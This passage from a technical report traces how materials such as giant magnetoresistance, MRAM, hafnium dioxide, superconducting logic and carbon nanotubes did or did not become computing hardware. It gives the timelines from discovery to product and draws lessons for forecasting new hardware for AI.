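Miller thought only one device had apparently met the criteria well enough for large systems. This device, from Bell Labs, combined light detectors with modulators and used electronics to let one light beam control another. Researchers there built working systems with more than 60,000 light beams and concluded that optics was best used for connections, which is how AI data centres now use it. *An optical transistor of the nonlinear resonant structure* (2026) states that nobody has yet made an optical transistor comparable to an electronic one.

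### Neural networks as an easier target

Supporters of polariton computing can reasonably reply that a neural network does not need logic gates. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as passing on only sums above a threshold. Errors that would ruin a logic circuit may only slightly reduce a network's accuracy. Zhen told Penn Today that many photonic AI chips already multiply with light but have to convert the signals to electronic form for the nonlinear step. A polariton switch could perform that step with light and avoid the conversion.

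The switch's energy use also compares much better in a neural network, where a neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 multiplications but only one nonlinear step. Spread over those multiplications, 4 femtojoules is 0.004 femtojoules each, and even the 300 femtojoules for ideal cooling adds only 0.3. The switch is already efficient enough for this use. But because there are so few nonlinear steps, replacing them alone would save an electronic chip very little energy. To be worthwhile, the system must also do the multiplications with light and have enough light left at the end to operate the switch.

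Experiments so far have been small, and most used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits on which ordinary software exceeds 99% accuracy. *Polariton lattices as binarized neuromorphic networks* (2024) gives the accuracy of a simple linear classifier as about 92%. The first polariton network, described in *Polaritonic neuromorphic computing outperforms linear classifiers* (2019), beat the linear method. It shone each image onto a cavity and used trained software to interpret the resulting pattern of light.

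Opala and Matuszewski describe two later experiments that reached about 96%. The first used pairs of condensates as simple gates, reused the hardware to act as about 100,000 neurons, and needed 16 picojoules of light per connection between neurons. They call this comparable to the most efficient electronics, but an H100 GPU uses about 0.7 picojoules per sixteen-bit operation for the whole chip. The second needed only 90 neurons because the team also trained the input weights, but the team did the final weighting in software.

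The larger claims come from calculations. One is the estimate that a polariton neuron could run on attojoules of energy, which assumes strong interactions at room temperature in a large all-optical system that nobody has built. In *Edge of Stability in Nonlinear Photonic Reservoirs*, Xu, Chong and Sun (2026) simulated 900 polariton nodes that sorted handwritten letters into 52 classes, one for each capital and lowercase letter. The accuracy was 70.3%, compared with 61.5% for a linear classifier and more than 85% for the best conventional networks. They put the theoretical speed above 100 billion letters a second, but the equipment that feeds in images and records the results would limit it to between 10,000 and a million letters a second.

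The polariton design is more accurate than the linear classifier, but it would require slightly more electronic arithmetic. An ordinary processor would have to apply 46,800 weights to the light from the 900 nodes, while the linear classifier needs about 40,800 for the original 784 pixels.

*Neural Networks with Exciton-Polariton Waveguides* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) notes that every demonstration so far has done at least part of the computation outside the polariton system. It proposes a mesh of channels that would apply the network's weights directly to the polaritons. In simulation, the mesh recovered damaged 45-pixel images of ten digits, although a conventional computer still had to update the weights during training.

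Laboratory work on adjustable connections is at a much earlier stage. In *Mirror-mediated long-range coupling and robust phase locking of spatially separated exciton-polariton condensates*, Liang, Alnatah and colleagues (2026) used an external mirror to link two condensates at 5 kelvins. Light from the two condensates produced an interference pattern with about 10% contrast, and the pattern disappeared when the team blocked the mirror. The link therefore works, but it joins only two condensates, and the light travels about 47 centimetres between them.

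## Histories of magnetic and hafnium materials that reached computers

Topological wires, Majorana qubits and polariton switches are all still in the laboratory, so we can't yet measure how long they take to reach computers. Giant magnetoresistance, magnetic memory and hafnium dioxide did reach computers, on recorded dates. Phase-change memory also reached computers, but Intel dropped the main product line based on it after five years. For each one, we can ask what a forecaster could have known before the product appeared.

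### Giant magnetoresistance

A hard disk drive stores bits as the directions of tiny magnetised areas, and a sensor in its read head detects their magnetic fields. In 1990 IBM began selling drives with a sensor whose resistance changes by a few per cent at most in a magnetic field. Lord Kelvin had described this effect, called magnetoresistance, in the 1850s. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Discovery of Giant Magnetoresistance* (2007), the consensus in the 1980s was that nobody could improve such sensors much.

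In 1988 Albert Fert's group in France and Peter Grünberg's in Germany independently found a much larger effect in stacks of iron and chromium layers a few atoms thick. The resistance of Fert's stack fell by almost 50% in a magnetic field at 4.2 kelvins. Grünberg, who promptly filed a patent, used a stack of only three layers. Physics Today's *Discoverers of giant magnetoresistance win this year's physics Nobel* reports that the resistance of this stack changed by 1.5%, but at room temperature.

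The effect depends on electron spin, which can point up or down. In a magnetic layer, electrons with one spin meet a low resistance *R*₁ and those with the other spin meet a high resistance *R*₂. If two magnetic layers point the same way, electrons with the favoured spin pass easily through both. If the layers point in opposite directions, every electron meets the high resistance in one of them. The total resistance is

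2*R*₁*R*₂ / (*R*₁ + *R*₂)  for layers pointing the same way, and

(*R*₁ + *R*₂) / 2  for layers pointing in opposite directions.

If *R*₁ is 1 and *R*₂ is 3, these come to 1.5 and 2, so turning one layer to match the other cuts the resistance by 25%.

The original stacks made poor sensors because their iron layers kept each other magnetized in opposite directions, and only a strong field could change this. A team at IBM's Almaden laboratory solved this with a structure it called the spin valve, which has two magnetic layers separated by copper. An additional layer next to one of them fixes its magnetization, while the other's can turn in the weak field of a bit on the disk. At rest, the two magnetizations are at right angles. The resistance depends on the cosine of the angle between them, so near this position it changes almost in proportion to the field.

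The team nearly missed this structure because an early test used copper that was too thin. In the Computer History Museum's *Invention, Development and Commercialization of GMR Heads oral history panel* (2019), Virgil Speriosu recalls running the test, seeing no useful signal and telling his colleagues that the idea had failed. About a year later Bernard Dieny, who did not know about that attempt, had the same idea and made samples with copper from about 1 to 4 nanometres thick. In early 1990 he found that the structure worked when the copper was thicker than about 2.2 nanometres.

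### From the spin valve to a disk drive

The team designed the spin valve to "drop in" where the older sensor had been, and copied as much of the existing production process as it could. The spin valve still took seven years to reach a product. The layer that held the magnet fixed contained manganese and corroded in air. It also stopped holding the magnet if the head touched the disk and heated up. Mustafa Pinarbasi, who worked on the production side, replaced it with nickel oxide and added a ruthenium layer 0.8 nanometres thick, with a tolerance of 0.1 nanometres. Colleagues told him this was "totally unmanufacturable". The eventual solution relied on a deposition method he had been developing for other parts of the head.

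Meanwhile, the number of bits per unit area of disk grew by about 60% a year in the 1990s, according to The New York Sun's *Physics Nobel Awarded for Work Leading to Computing Breakthrough*. At that rate, the area of a bit would have shrunk 27-fold between Dieny's first success and the first product. Rapid improvement in existing hardware usually makes it harder for a new material to be adopted, but here it helped, because disks could not keep improving without a more sensitive head.

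By late 1996 IBM had concluded that the older sensor could not keep up and that giant magnetoresistance was the only available replacement. In *IBM Deskstar 16GP (14GXP)*, Scranton (2012) describes how he and a colleague limited the risk by choosing a high-capacity desktop drive that would sell in small numbers, so the factory could meet demand even with a poor yield, and by adding a circuit that could reset a disturbed head. IBM announced the drive in November 1997. Almost immediately, accelerated lifetime tests predicted an unacceptable failure rate. Engineers then found that sensitivity stopped falling at about 85% of its original value, and on 24 December IBM approved the drive for shipment. By 2000 every new disk drive used giant magnetoresistance sensors.

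A forecaster in 1988 would have had reasons for optimism because the effect was large, a patent already described its use in a sensor, and drive makers were about to adopt magnetoresistive heads. But the patent proposed three designs in about ten lines, and Dieny recalls that IBM was the only group working on spin valves until 1995. Most others pursued the two designs that were not adopted. By 1991 a forecaster could reasonably have expected some form of giant magnetoresistance in disk drives, but would have found it hard to say which form or when. Strong evidence about timing came only in late 1996, a year before the product.

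### Tunnel junctions and magnetic memory

A magnetic tunnel junction has a thin insulating barrier in place of the copper. Electrons cross the barrier by quantum tunnelling more easily when the magnets on either side point the same way. Michel Julliere reported the effect in 1975, measuring a change in resistance of about 14% at low temperature. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that his work went almost unnoticed until giant magnetoresistance revived interest. In 1995 two groups using aluminium oxide barriers reported changes of 12% and 18% at room temperature. Two more groups published results with magnesium oxide barriers in 2004, and by 2007 such barriers had produced changes of more than 200%.

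A large change in resistance matters for memory because no two cells are identical. Suppose a cell's resistance is 10,000 ohms for a 0 and 18% higher for a 1, and both values vary by up to 10% from cell to cell. Some 0s would have a higher resistance than some 1s. With a change of 200%, a 1 would have a resistance of at least 27,000 ohms and a 0 at most 11,000, so a circuit could easily tell them apart.

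Freescale began selling the first commercial MRAM chip in 2006. It wrote each bit with the magnetic field from currents in nearby wires. Smaller cells need a stronger field, because a smaller magnet must resist turning more strongly to keep heat from flipping it at random. In 1996, John Slonczewski and Luc Berger had separately predicted that a current of electrons with aligned spins could turn a magnet directly, and experiments soon confirmed it. This let chipmakers write a bit by sending current through the cell itself, and the current needed does not grow as the magnet shrinks. Samsung began volume production of embedded MRAM, built into the same chip as a processor, in 2019.

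Embedded MRAM is mainly used to replace flash memory, which holds a small processor's program when the power is off. Yole Group's *Emerging Non-Volatile Memory 2026* (2026) says that embedded flash stops shrinking efficiently below the 28-nanometre generation, while MRAM is already available at around 22 and 28 nanometres. TechInsights' *Embedded & Emerging Memory Technology Roadmap* (2026) reports that TSMC and NXP have introduced 16-nanometre automotive chips with MRAM. TechInsights (2025) also confirmed that Shanghai Siproin, in China, is shipping standalone MRAM chips.

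The MRAM market is still small. Everspin, a specialist MRAM maker descended from Freescale's business, had record revenue of $20.6 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Everspin Tech Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*). Of this, $16.9 million came from MRAM products for uses such as factory equipment, data-centre storage, dialysis machines and defibrillators, which need memory that keeps its data when the power fails. Yole Group puts 2025 revenue at about $0.3 billion for all newer types of embedded memory, including MRAM, and about $0.1 billion for separate chips. It forecasts that embedded MRAM alone will reach about $1.1 billion by 2031, which would require very rapid growth.

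MRAM is also getting closer to AI hardware. MRAM-Info's *Embedded MRAM* (2026) reports that SEMIFIVE and ICY Tech have finished designing an AI chip for small devices, using Samsung's 8-nanometre MRAM process. Mertens's *Recent MRAM industry news March 2026* (2026) lists Samsung's plan for a 5-nanometre version by 2027. Everspin and MaxLinear have signed an agreement to evaluate MRAM in AI servers for tasks such as buffering data before it is written to storage. None of these developments replaces the high-bandwidth memory beside an AI accelerator with MRAM. Topological insulators are candidates for a later type of MRAM, which Yole Group still lists among prospective technologies.

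The same tunnelling effect became much more widely used in disk drives. Scranton writes that Seagate introduced tunnel-junction heads in 2004 and that the rest of the industry followed in 2005. Seagate's heads came nine years after the 1995 results, the same lag as for giant magnetoresistance. Freescale's memory took only two years longer, but MRAM was still a specialist product two decades later, whereas tunnel junctions became standard in disk heads almost at once. In read heads they replaced a worse sensor, while in memory they had to compete with several established technologies that were cheaper or denser. A forecaster in 1995 could have predicted with some confidence that tunnel junctions would lead to products, but would have needed to study each market to predict how widely those products would be used.

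### Hafnium dioxide

A transistor's gate and channel act as the two plates of a capacitor, with the gate insulator between them. Their capacitance is

*C* = *k* *ε*₀ *A* / *t*

where *A* is the area, *t* is the thickness of the insulator, *ε*₀ is a constant and *k* measures how strongly the insulator responds to an electric field. As transistors shrank, manufacturers made the insulator thinner to keep the gate's control over the channel. By the early 2000s they had reduced silicon dioxide to about 1.2 nanometres, only a few atoms thick. Electrons tunnel through a layer that thin, and the leakage grows roughly tenfold for every 0.2 nanometres removed.

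A material with a higher *k* can be thicker and still give the same capacitance. Silicon dioxide has a *k* of 3.9, and hafnium dioxide has a *k* of about 20. Two nanometres of hafnium dioxide therefore give the same capacitance as 0.4 nanometres of silicon dioxide. In practice, a thin layer of silicon dioxide remains underneath. If that layer is 0.6 nanometres thick, the whole stack is 2.6 nanometres thick but has the same capacitance as 1 nanometre of silicon dioxide, with far less leakage.

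Researchers in the 1990s considered many replacements for silicon dioxide, including oxides of titanium, tantalum, aluminium, zirconium and hafnium. The material needed a high dielectric constant (*k*), and it also had to block electrons and survive contact with hot silicon. In 1996 Hubbard and Schlom used published thermodynamic data to show that most simple oxides would react with silicon at about 730 °C. Hafnium dioxide was among the few exceptions, but it worked poorly with the silicon gates then in use and slowed the electrons in the channel. When Intel switched to a hafnium-based insulator in 2007, it also changed the gate to metal. SemiAnalysis dates the rest of the industry's switch to three years later.

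Intel's product came 11 years after the 1996 calculation. Reichmanis, writing from Bell Labs in the early 2000s, says a research concept usually takes 10 to 15 years to become a product. Her examples include new light-sensitive coatings for patterning chips, which took about ten years from the start of applied research even though companies tried to shorten the process.

By the late 1990s, a forecaster could have predicted that silicon dioxide would need a replacement within about a decade, because the physics of its leakage was well understood. Predicting that the replacement would be hafnium-based would have been harder, because zirconium dioxide has similar properties and was a serious rival. Manufacturers also delayed the switch by adding nitrogen to silicon dioxide. The better forecast at that stage would have been that some insulator with a high *k* would replace silicon dioxide, with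 the probability divided among several materials.

### An unexpected second use

Nobody would have included ferroelectricity in that forecast. In 2011 Böscke and colleagues reported that thin films of hafnium dioxide containing a little silicon can be ferroelectric, which means they keep an electric polarisation after the voltage is removed and so can store a bit. The ordinary crystal forms of hafnium dioxide are too symmetrical for this, but heating the film under a layer of titanium nitride produced a different form. Some of the team had been working on insulators for memory chips at Qimonda, a German manufacturer that went bankrupt in 2009.

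Ferroelectric hafnium dioxide looked unusually easy to commercialise. Older ferroelectrics contain elements that chipmakers dislike, such as lead, and work poorly in very thin films. Chip factories had already been depositing hafnium dioxide for four years when its ferroelectricity was discovered. Yet in 2026 Yole Group still places ferroelectric memories based on it among technologies with a long path to commercialisation. The factories' experience with the material did not make new devices based on it reliable or create a market for them.

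### Phase-change memory

Phase-change memory stores a bit in an alloy that has high resistance when glassy and low resistance when crystalline. A short, strong pulse of current melts a small region, which then cools too quickly to crystallise. A longer, weaker pulse crystallises it again. Stanford Ovshinsky described this kind of electrical switching in 1968, and work by him and his colleagues led to a 1970 article, co-written by Intel's Gordon Moore, on a 256-bit memory. The material first succeeded in rewritable optical discs, where a laser does the heating.

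Intel and Micron announced a fast new memory called 3D XPoint in 2015. They avoided the term "phase-change", but outside analysts found a phase-change alloy in the chips. Intel sold the memory as Optane from 2017, first in storage drives and later in modules that sat beside a server's main memory. It was faster than flash and cheaper per bit than main memory, and it kept its data without power. But flash and main memory kept getting cheaper, and customers needed particular Intel processors and modified software to get the full benefit of the modules. Micron left the business in 2021, and Intel announced the end of Optane in 2022.

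The technology is still used, but in a smaller role. Yole Group says phase-change memory comes largely from one company, STMicroelectronics, which builds it into processors for cars. Yole thinks broad use of memories like Optane is unlikely before 2031, partly because manufacturers are spending on high-bandwidth memory and other established types for AI.

In 1970 a forecaster could have cited a working chip and a respected supporter at Intel and still been decades early. In 2017 a product made in volume would have seemed to confirm the forecast. Whether Optane counts as a success depends on whether a product has to last to qualify.

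| Technology | Start | End | Lag (years) | Place in the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant magnetoresistance | Discovery, 1988 | First disk drive, 1997 | 9 | Disk read head |
| Tunnel-junction heads | Low-temperature effect, 1975 | First disk drive, 2004 | 29 | Disk read head |
| Tunnel-junction heads | Room-temperature effect, 1995 | First disk drive, 2004 | 9 | Disk read head |
| MRAM written by a magnetic field | Room-temperature effect, 1995 | First commercial chip, 2006 | 11 | Separate memory chip |
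| Embedded MRAM | Spin-transfer theory, 1996 | Samsung's volume production, 2019 | 23 | Memory inside small processors |
| Hafnium dioxide insulator | Stability calculation, 1996 | Volume production, 2007 | 11 | Transistor gates in processors |
| Ferroelectric hafnium dioxide | Publication, 2011 | No mainstream product by 2026 | More than 15 | None yet |
| Phase-change memory | Publication, 1968 | Optane, 2017 | 49 | Storage drives and server memory, until Intel's exit |

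### Conditions the successes shared

Giant magnetoresistance and hafnium dioxide each solved a problem that was holding back a whole industry. Signals in disk heads were getting too weak, and gate insulators were leaking. MRAM began to spread inside processors when embedded flash stopped shrinking. Optane offered a useful compromise between two kinds of memory, but computers could work without it.

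Each successful material also fit an existing manufacturing process, or could with moderate changes. IBM could make spin valves with equipment related to what it already used, and Intel could add hafnium dioxide while keeping the silicon channel. Finally, the finished products changed little, so customers had less to adapt to than with Optane modules. A disk drive with the new head still plugged into the same computer, and a processor with hafnium in its gates ran the same software.

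The size of a physical effect was a poorer guide to whether computers would use it. In colossal magnetoresistance, the resistance of certain manganese compounds can change by several orders of magnitude more than in giant magnetoresistance. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences judged in 2007 that the colossal effect was unlikely to become useful, mainly because it needs very strong magnetic fields, and mainstream computers still do not use it.

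These conditions are easier to identify now that the outcomes are known than they were at the time. Speriosu recalls that IBM's head engineers saw no need for a better sensor in 1990 because they were still busy with the older one. The ruthenium layer looked incompatible with production until Pinarbasi showed that a machine could deposit it. Someone who starts from a success can nearly always find a need that it met, and a list of successes leaves out the failures that satisfied the same conditions.

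The magnetic cases are not independent evidence either. Pinarbasi says that factories now make MRAM with tools and structures that grew out of work on disk heads. Tunnel-junction heads and MRAM therefore had an advantage that a material from an unrelated field would lack, and counting them as separate successes would exaggerate how often new materials become computing hardware.

Even when a forecaster identifies the conditions correctly, several candidates may satisfy them. All three designs in Grünberg's patent were for the same place in a disk drive, and zirconium dioxide could have met the same need as hafnium dioxide. Niobium phosphide, ruthenium and molybdenum are now all candidates to replace copper in the thinnest wires.

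## Histories of superconducting logic and carbon nanotubes

Engineers have built small computers from superconducting switches and from carbon nanotube transistors. Companies have tried to make superconducting computers since the 1950s, and researchers have made nanotube transistors since 1998, but no mainstream processor uses either technology.

### The Josephson junction as a switch

A Josephson junction is two superconductors separated by an insulating layer about a nanometre thick. In 1962 Brian Josephson, a student at Cambridge, predicted that pairs of electrons could tunnel through such a layer without resistance, and experiments soon confirmed it. The resistance stays at zero only up to a certain current, above which a voltage of a few millivolts appears. A small magnetic field lowers that limit, so a current in a nearby wire can switch the junction from zero voltage (a 0) to a nonzero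 voltage (a 1).

Hayakawa (1986), in *Josephson computer technology*, reports that Josephson devices switch in less than 10 picoseconds and use a few microwatts, about a thousandth of the power that semiconductor devices then used. At three microwatts and 10 picoseconds, each switching operation takes about 30 attojoules.

Companies had already abandoned one superconducting switch, the cryotron. By 1961 General Electric had a cryotron memory circuit at least as sophisticated as some silicon circuits, according to the historian Mody (2016). The company gave up on cryotrons within about a year because silicon circuits were easier to mass-produce and worked at room temperature.

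### IBM's Josephson computer

Juri Matisoo at IBM used equipment left over from the cryotron project to make Josephson junctions, and in 1966 he showed one switching in less than a nanosecond. IBM's Josephson project grew over the next 15 years. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which hoped for a machine fast enough to break Soviet codes, agreed in 1972 to pay about a quarter of the cost. In the early 1980s the project employed about 125 people and cost about $20 million a year. Even Robert Keyes, an IBM physicist later known for his scepticism about rivals to the transistor, wrote in 1975 that Josephson devices seemed the most likely route to a much larger and faster computer.

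In 1980 IBM asked a committee under Emerson Pugh to predict how far silicon would improve over the next 15 years. The committee estimated that a Josephson chip could someday be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip that gave off the same heat. Supporters of IBM's Josephson project saw no reason to stop, while silicon specialists thought the advantage too small for the risk. Twelve of the 15 members of a task force voted to cancel the project. Joseph Logue, one of the other three, argued that bad management had made it impossible to judge the technology. IBM gave him two years to run the project, and he concentrated on manufacturing. Pugh's second study found a smaller advantage, and IBM cancelled the project on 23 September 1983.

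Hayakawa, who led a rival Japanese project, says IBM made its decision because semiconductors were improving quickly and IBM was struggling to design a cache, the fast memory that a processor uses most. Researchers at IBM and the Japanese company NTT had built one-kilobit memories, but by 1986 neither group had got one to work fully. Former members of IBM's project told Mody that the decision was right, but they still disagree about the reason.

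Some histories of superconducting logic blame a fault called punch-through. Once a junction had switched on, it stayed on until its current stopped, so the supply current had to reverse direction every cycle to reset the whole chip. Punch-through occurred when the current reversed too quickly and some junctions failed to reset. Hayakawa says the reversal had to take more than 600 picoseconds. That would have kept the clock below about 1.7 gigahertz, even though a gate could switch in 10 picoseconds.

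Japan's government funded its own effort until 1989. Tech Monitor reported that Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory had built a complete computer from four chips and 26,000 junctions, and that the laboratory claimed it ran a billion instructions a second. The Japanese programme nevertheless concluded, like IBM, that silicon had improved too fast to catch.

### Single-flux-quantum logic

In the mid-1980s Konstantin Likharev and colleagues in Moscow developed a kind of superconducting logic that avoids punch-through. It represents bits as very short voltage pulses. Each pulse carries exactly one quantum of magnetic flux,

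Φ₀ = *h* / 2*e* ≈ 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ volt-seconds,

which is equivalent to one millivolt for about two picoseconds. After each pulse the junction returns to zero voltage by itself, so the chip can run on a steady current. The energy of one switching operation is roughly

*E* ≈ *I* Φ₀

where *I* is the largest current the junction carries without resistance. For a typical 0.1 milliamperes, this is 0.2 attojoules.

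The table's figures include the energy for ideal cooling at 4 kelvins, which is again 74 times the heat removed. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites the experiments on the shift register, a chain of circuits that passes bits along, and the adiabatic circuit, which saves energy by switching gradually.

| Device | Energy (attojoules) | With ideal cooling (attojoules) | Speed |
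|---|---|---|---|
| Josephson gate of the 1980s | 30 | 2,250 | Under 10 ps |
| Single-flux-quantum junction | 0.2 | 15 | About 2 ps |
| Single-flux-quantum shift register, 2012 | 4.0 per bit | 300 | 18 GHz |
| Adiabatic superconducting logic, 2013 | 0.01 | 0.75 | Usually a few GHz |
| Nikonov and Young's CMOS transistor | 20 | None needed | 0.25 ps |

Silicon has therefore caught up with the switch that IBM was developing, even before counting the energy used for cooling. With an ideal refrigerator, a single-flux-quantum junction keeps a small advantage over the CMOS transistor, but real refrigerators need several times as much energy, which would remove that advantage.

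The stronger argument for superconducting logic is about wiring and heat. imec's *The need for sustainable hardware* points out that superconducting wires would save most of the energy that processors use to move data. The chip also gives off little heat, so its clock can run faster. NSA's *Superconducting Technology Assessment* (2005) considered 50-gigahertz clocks attainable for whole systems, and small circuits had already reached 770 gigahertz.

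Low density offsets much of that speed. One microprocessor in the NSA assessment had 63,000 junctions on a square centimetre, when silicon chips had several hundred million transistors. A clock 15 times faster cannot make up for having thousands of times fewer switches. The junctions are hard to pack closely because a circuit stores a bit as one flux quantum (Φ₀) in a loop of wire, and the loop's inductance times its current has to be about Φ₀. At 0.1 milliamperes, the loop needs an inductance of about 20 picohenries, which typically takes tens of micrometres of wire. A larger current would allow a smaller loop but use more energy. Dense memory is difficult to build for the same reason.

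The NSA's panel nevertheless concluded that no significant research problems remained, and the chip industry's roadmap rated the technology the most mature alternative to CMOS. The panel recommended spending $372–437 million over five years so that design of a computer capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second could begin by 2010. IBM's Roadrunner, a supercomputer made from conventional chips, reached that speed in 2008. The panel expected no substantial private investment because it saw no commercial demand. Its technical optimism is weak evidence, because most of its members were specialists in superconducting technology and its chairman, John Pinkston, had followed IBM's project for the NSA in the 1970s.

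### New programmes for AI and quantum computers

AI has made investors more interested in superconducting logic, because data centres now use so much power that a large refrigerator may be worth its cost. The Star's *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* (2025) reports that Snowcap expects its chips to deliver 25 times the performance per watt of the best current chips, after allowing for cooling. At the rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues cite for GPUs, silicon chips would reach that efficiency in about 12 years. eeNews Europe's *Snowcap raises 23m for super cooled computing* reports that Snowcap's chips would run at 4.5 kelvins and use standard 300 mm wafers, and that the company planned test chips for the end of 2026.

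imec's *Superconducting computing* puts the possible gain in energy efficiency at up to 200 times. Both this figure and Snowcap's are developers' predictions for complete systems that nobody has built. Imec's effort is also small. A presentation published by imec (2026) lists more than 25 people, about a fifth of the number IBM employed at its peak.

Great Sky, another start-up, makes superconducting chips that communicate with light. It has raised $14 million and claims to process video more than a million times faster than standard GPUs running conventional models (Jones (2026), in *AI bubble driving interest in chip alternatives*). In a much more modest published test, one of its chips kept up with recorded data from a fusion experiment at a million samples a second (ExecutiveGov (2026), *Brookhaven-Led Team Tests Superconducting AI Chip*). Ordinary chips can handle that rate, but the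 Brookhaven-led team wants to use the chip inside fusion equipment, where it expects silicon to fail.

Quantum computers offer a more natural market because superconducting qubits have to be cold anyway. In March 2026 SEEQC announced that a superconducting logic chip had controlled the five-qubit processor it was bonded to, at a temperature close to absolute zero. Such chips could replace many of the wires that now run from each qubit to electronics at room temperature.

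### Carbon nanotube transistors

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of graphene rolled into a cylinder, often about a nanometre wide. Sumio Iijima drew wide attention to nanotubes in 1991. The gate controls the current very well in a channel this thin, so a nanotube transistor can switch with very little energy (*The carbon nanotube integrated circuit goes three dimensional*, Physics Today, 2017).

Max Shulaker and colleagues at Stanford built the first computer made entirely of nanotube transistors in 2013. It had 178 transistors and worked on one bit at a time. In 2019 Shulaker's group, by then at MIT, reported a 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 transistors in *Modern microprocessor built from complementary carbon nanotube transistors* (Hills, Lau and colleagues). The processor ran a program that printed "Hello, world!" Physics World compares its 1.5-micrometre features with those of Intel's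 80386 processor from 1985, which had about 275,000 transistors.

### One metallic tube in ten thousand

A nanotube is a semiconductor or a metal depending on the angle at which its carbon sheet is rolled. *Carbon Based Electronics Infrastructure* (Cleavelin, 2009) reports that the usual growth method produces about one metallic tube for every two semiconducting ones. A metallic tube conducts at any gate voltage, so a transistor containing one cannot turn off fully.

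High-performance circuits need more than 120 tubes per micrometre (Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *High-Density Horizontal Arrays of Single-Chirality Carbon Nanotubes*). A transistor 50 nanometres wide would then contain six. If a fraction *q* of the tubes is metallic, the chance that a transistor has at least one of them is

*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)⁶ ≈ 6*q*  when *q* is small.

If one carbon nanotube in 10,000 is metallic, the probability *p* that a transistor is faulty is 0.0006, so a chip with a billion transistors would have about 600,000 faulty ones. Even with only one tube per transistor, it would have 100,000.

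| Semiconducting tubes | Faulty transistors in a billion | Faulty transistors in 100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 67%, as grown | 912 million | 91 billion |
| 99.99% | 600,000 | 60 million |
| 99.999999% | 60 | 6,000 |

According to MIT News, advanced circuits would need carbon nanotubes that are 99.999999% pure, which is "virtually impossible to produce today". That purity would also be hard to verify, because a laboratory would have to test about 300 million tubes without finding a metallic one to be 95% confident of it.

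Manufacturers can try to remove metallic tubes before they reach the wafer, or burn them out afterwards by passing a large current through them. Burning leaves gaps and requires extra circuitry. Hills and colleagues instead designed their processor to tolerate metallic tubes. The tubes disrupt some combinations of logic gates much more than others, so the team avoided the vulnerable ones. HPCwire's *MIT researchers build carbon nanotube microprocessor* (2019) reports that this lowered the required purity to 99.99%, which suppliers already offered.

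The faulty transistors still leak, however. At 1 volt, Liu and colleagues' transistors carry 0.8 milliamperes per micrometre of width, or about 7 microamperes per tube at a density of 120 tubes per micrometre. If a metallic tube carries the same current and its transistor should be off half the time, 600,000 faulty transistors would waste about 2 watts, and a chip with 100 billion transistors would waste about 200 watts. The design method therefore makes a chip of moderate size plausible, but an AI accelerator would still need purer tubes.

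### From replacing silicon to sitting on top of it

In 2019 Shulaker said that nanotube products could be on sale in as few as five years, and that it was "no longer a question of if, but when" (TechSpot's *Existing processors could get a boost from swapping silicon for carbon nanotubes*). Happich's *CNT transistors easily processed on 200mm wafers* describes nanotube transistors made in two commercial silicon factories, with a deposition process more than a thousand times faster than the laboratory version. But five years after Shulaker's prediction, no mainstream processor used nanotube transistors.

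Academic chips have not grown steadily either. The Peking University AI processor described in *A carbon-nanotube-based tensor processing unit* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 3,000 transistors, fewer than the 2019 chip. Live Science's *Specialist 'carbon nanotube' AI chip built by Chinese scientists* gives its power as 295 microwatts and the design's efficiency as a trillion operations per joule, below the H100's 1.4 trillion. In 2026 Liu and colleagues, also at Peking University, used flowing solvents to line up 100 to 200 tubes per micrometre. This meets the density target, but purity still depends on separate sorting steps.

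The most practical recent use of nanotubes combines them with silicon. In December 2025, researchers presented a chip made by the US manufacturer SkyWater, with nanotube transistors and memory built above silicon transistors at no more than 415 °C (Carnegie Mellon University's *Technical Session at IEDM* (2025)). It had four times the throughput of a flat chip of the same area with silicon transistors and the same type of memory. Penn Engineering's *Scientists and U.S. Foundry Achieve 3D Chip Breakthrough to Accelerate AI* (2025) reports that simulated versions with more layers were up to 12 times better on AI workloads.

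These results are hard to compare with the original goal. According to SkyWater, DARPA hoped in 2017 that stacked chips with 90-nanometre features would perform up to 50 times better than flat 7-nanometre ones. The fourfold gain is relative to a flat chip of the same older generation. It also comes largely from shorter, denser connections between memory and logic. Other materials that tolerate low-temperature processing could provide these too.

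Silicon has kept improving too. In 2009 Cleavelin, who worked for a nanotube memory company seeking government money, wrote that physical limits would slow or stop silicon's progress within a few years, and the industry's roadmap was also promoting carbon electronics. In June 2026 IBM announced a silicon technology that stacks transistors and fits nearly 100 billion of them on a chip the size of a fingernail (Evertiq's *IBM debuts ‘world’s first’ sub-1 nanometer chip technology* (2026)). Its design allows different materials in different layers, so it could eventually make room for a new channel material.

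### Failed or unfinished

Both programmes can reasonably be called failures if the aim was to replace silicon in processors. Superconducting logic has had several well-funded attempts, and silicon's progress helped end both the cryotron and the Josephson projects. Anyone who excludes such cases because they might still succeed will overestimate how often materials discoveries become computing hardware.

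But no known law of physics rules out either technology, and a cancelled programme can restart with better materials. IBM's junctions used soft lead alloys that changed in storage, while later ones used niobium, which is much more stable. The IBM physicist Rolf Landauer wrote that companies discard such candidates knowing that "the decision may not last forever". Research on magnetic tunnel junctions also revived after years of neglect.

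The requirements for computing hardware also change. In 2009 the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative listed room-temperature operation among its requirements for a successor to the CMOS switch (Welser, *Overview of the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative*, 2009), which ruled out superconducting logic. That requirement made sense for phones and laptops, but an AI data centre can accommodate the refrigeration that superconducting logic needs.

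If a forecast has a deadline, a programme with no product by that date counts as a failure, even if work on it continues. For a longer forecast, it matters whether new demand from AI removes the old obstacle. AI's need for energy makes cooling easier to justify, but AI also needs a lot of memory, which has been a weakness of superconducting computers since the 1980s. The NSA's 2005 roadmap included a milestone of 128 kilobytes of cold memory, while a Rubin GPU has up to 288 gigabytes of memory beside it. A superconducting accelerator would probably have to fetch most of its data from conventional memory, and the NSA's panel already considered moving data in and out of the cold to be one of the main unsolved problems.

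## The history of organic electronics

Organic semiconductors have done far better commercially than superconducting logic or carbon nanotubes. They produce the light in more than half of new smartphone screens. But no mainstream processor uses them, and even the transistors that control those screens contain silicon or a metal oxide instead.

### A plastic that conducts

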